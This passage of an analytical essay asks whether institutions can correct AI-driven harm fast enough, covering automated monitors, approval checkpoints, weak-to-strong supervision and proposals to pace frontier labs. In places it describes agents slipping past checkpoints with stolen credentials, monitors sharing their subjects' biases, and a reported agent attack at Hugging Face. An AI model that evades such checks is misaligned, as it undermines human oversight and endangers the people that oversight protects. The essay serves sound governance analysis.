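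A limit on the speed-up would rule out runaway growth, but correctors might still be too slow. If a harm that doubles once a year starts to grow five times as fast, the longest delay at which a simple correction still works falls from about 17 months to about three and a half. Governments could act within 17 months far more easily than within three and a half.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this might matter. On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

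Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof without an expensive experiment, so success there is weaker evidence about work that depends on experiments. But Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. A government whose laws take five years to write would have reason to prepare even if Erdil is right and Patel is wrong.

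### Whether AI can speed up the correctors too

If AI speeds up correction as much as it speeds up harm, people may be no worse off. That requires the total delay in the correction loop to fall as fast as the growth rate rises, which is difficult when AI speeds up only some parts of the loop.

Suppose a regulator needs three months to notice a problem, three to find the cause, three to decide on a response and three to carry it out. If AI does the first two steps ten times as fast, the loop delay falls from 12 months to 6.6. That compensates for growth up to 1.8 times as fast. If harm rose in step with capability, METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would already slightly exceed that limit.

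Noticing a fault is the easiest step for AI to speed up. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a worthwhile gain, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

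Changes in the models themselves may be taking longer to notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view 113 days after 15 July.

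People outside the companies were also at a disadvantage because the strongest models were not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from a single jump, the pace had not changed. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

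AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to diagnose a technical problem. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

AI can also research how to supervise AI. In April 2026 Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and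 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Decisions are harder to speed up, because people have to understand what they are approving. Anthropic's staff now have more ideas and proposed projects than they can pursue, and software maintainers face a similar backlog of reported flaws. A laboratory could remove the delay by letting AI approve routine changes on its own, but staff would then have to decide which changes counted as routine.

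Lawmaking has the longest delays, some of them deliberate. AI can summarise evidence and draft a bill overnight, but it cannot bring forward an election or shorten the months that a legislature gives citizens to object. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, a pace too slow to defend a forest from an army with axes.

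Trust may be the tightest limit, because people can hand a decision to an AI corrector only if they have good reason to rely on it, and a record of good performance takes time to build. If a laboratory replaces its monitoring model every few months, each new version starts with a short record. Keeping an older, better-understood monitor means using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic's agents had only partly solved.

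A monitor may also share the faults of the system it checks, as identical flight computers do. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude had completed its tasks and whether its research suggestions were good. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of cases, but a preference for Claude's own way of working could influence both Claude's work and its assessment of that work.

AI can therefore help correct harm as quickly as it occurs when people are willing to automate the entire response, for example by stopping a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet. When the response needs public consent or a judgement about an unfamiliar system, faster detection mostly adds to the backlog of decisions.

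### Can approval checkpoints hold back a very capable system?

Institutions can make the AI system wait instead of speeding up correction. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes the case for this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a system can cause a catastrophe only if it has enough control over the world and enough knowledge, and that limiting these works better than limiting its intelligence.

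His argument rests on a simulation of agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)·r

Each test takes the same time for every agent, so intelligence helps only by avoiding wasted tests. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a very capable agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of testing a useful one, while an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance. The capable agent is therefore 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

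Luuk then made some of the discoveries depend on outside approval, which takes extra time. In a purely digital setting, this cut the capable agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if the ordinary agent needs 86 days and the capable one 10, adding 32 days of waiting to both makes the totals 118 and 42. The capable agent wasted little time before, so the wait makes up most of its total.

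This supports the modest claim that compulsory waiting slows even a system that makes almost no mistakes. But the capable agent still finishes first, and reducing its relative advantage does not by itself make anyone safer. The 32 days help only if somebody uses them to examine what the agent proposes to do, because an official who approves every request after a month delays the agent without correcting it.

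The ceiling of nine also depends on the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A real system might invent a quicker test or run thousands at once. This matters less for discoveries that depend on physical experiments. In the simulation, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were digital. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems and leaves out races between competitors.

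He also excludes the case that matters most here, which is an agent that checkpoints cannot stop because it gets around them before anyone responds and then acts at once. Luuk's examples are financial transfers at machine speed and the use of stolen credentials to reconfigure cloud computers. OpenAI's agents came close to this at Hugging Face in July 2026. For such cases, Luuk recommends gates that software alone cannot open, such as physical keys and approval by more than one person, but he expects commercial pressure to weaken them because they slow everything down.

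Only some AI research moves too fast for human approval. Agents can run small experiments in minutes, and no committee could approve each one. But training a leading model occupies a large computing centre for weeks or months, and the centre's owners can block the run or cut the power partway through. Agents would find it hard to avoid a human check at that stage unless they already controlled the centre. They could still find better methods in small experiments and save them for the next approved run.

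Luuk is sceptical of limiting intelligence itself. He argues that if a system improves very quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge will work anyway. This is a strong objection to weakening a system that is already running, but it has less force against an agreement not to build the next one yet, because laboratories can make that agreement in advance.

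### Proposals to slow the frontier

Slowing AI development would lower the growth rate instead of shortening the delay. In the example with ε = 0.5, halving the loop delay postpones the point at which correction fails from 0.9 years to 1.9, while halving the growth rate a postpones it to 3.8. At least in this model, slowing AI development therefore helps more than speeding up institutions by the same factor.

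On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) puts the total at 1,224.

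The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down. The request was deliberately modest, which may explain why so many competitors could agree on it.

The heads of the laboratories followed with statements in September. Amodei argued that the industry must control how fast frontier AI advances. He and Altman promised outside evaluators permanent access. This access does not slow development by itself, but companies that agree to a limit need someone to confirm that the others are complying.

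Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles a pre-set halt with a condition for restarting. It also means that a delay in learning how to monitor models would automatically delay the next model.

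In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he warned that a limit based on loss would ignore the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Such a limit would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

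Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best models overall. Ivanov infers that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Halving the pace would still be valuable, as the example above shows, but it would not stop self-improvement.

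Competition is the most common objection to any slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each laboratory gains by continuing no matter what its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads, but says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Countries face the same problem, and many people in the US fear that a slowdown would give China the lead.

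This objection is strong against acting alone but weaker against preparing to act together, which is all the July statement requested. A laboratory far enough ahead could also slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but no laboratory can be sure how far ahead it is when rivals keep their best models private.

Verification is a harder problem. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A company that cheated while others paused could gain a decisive lead. The inspections and trust behind earlier arms control agreements took decades to build. Measurements are also difficult to compare. Companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so the same loss can mean different things at two companies. Inspectors could avoid that problem by comparing each company's models only with its own earlier ones.

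A slowdown would also mean lost or delayed benefits. If AI would have helped find a cure a year earlier, some patients will die because of the delay. How much is lost depends on how soon new models would have reached people. Anthropic expects physical and social bottlenecks to set the pace for most people even if AI builds itself, since no model can shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects. People could also keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause. The loss would therefore be smaller for a short slowdown while adoption catches up, and larger for a long one that held back a model able to do research no current system can do.
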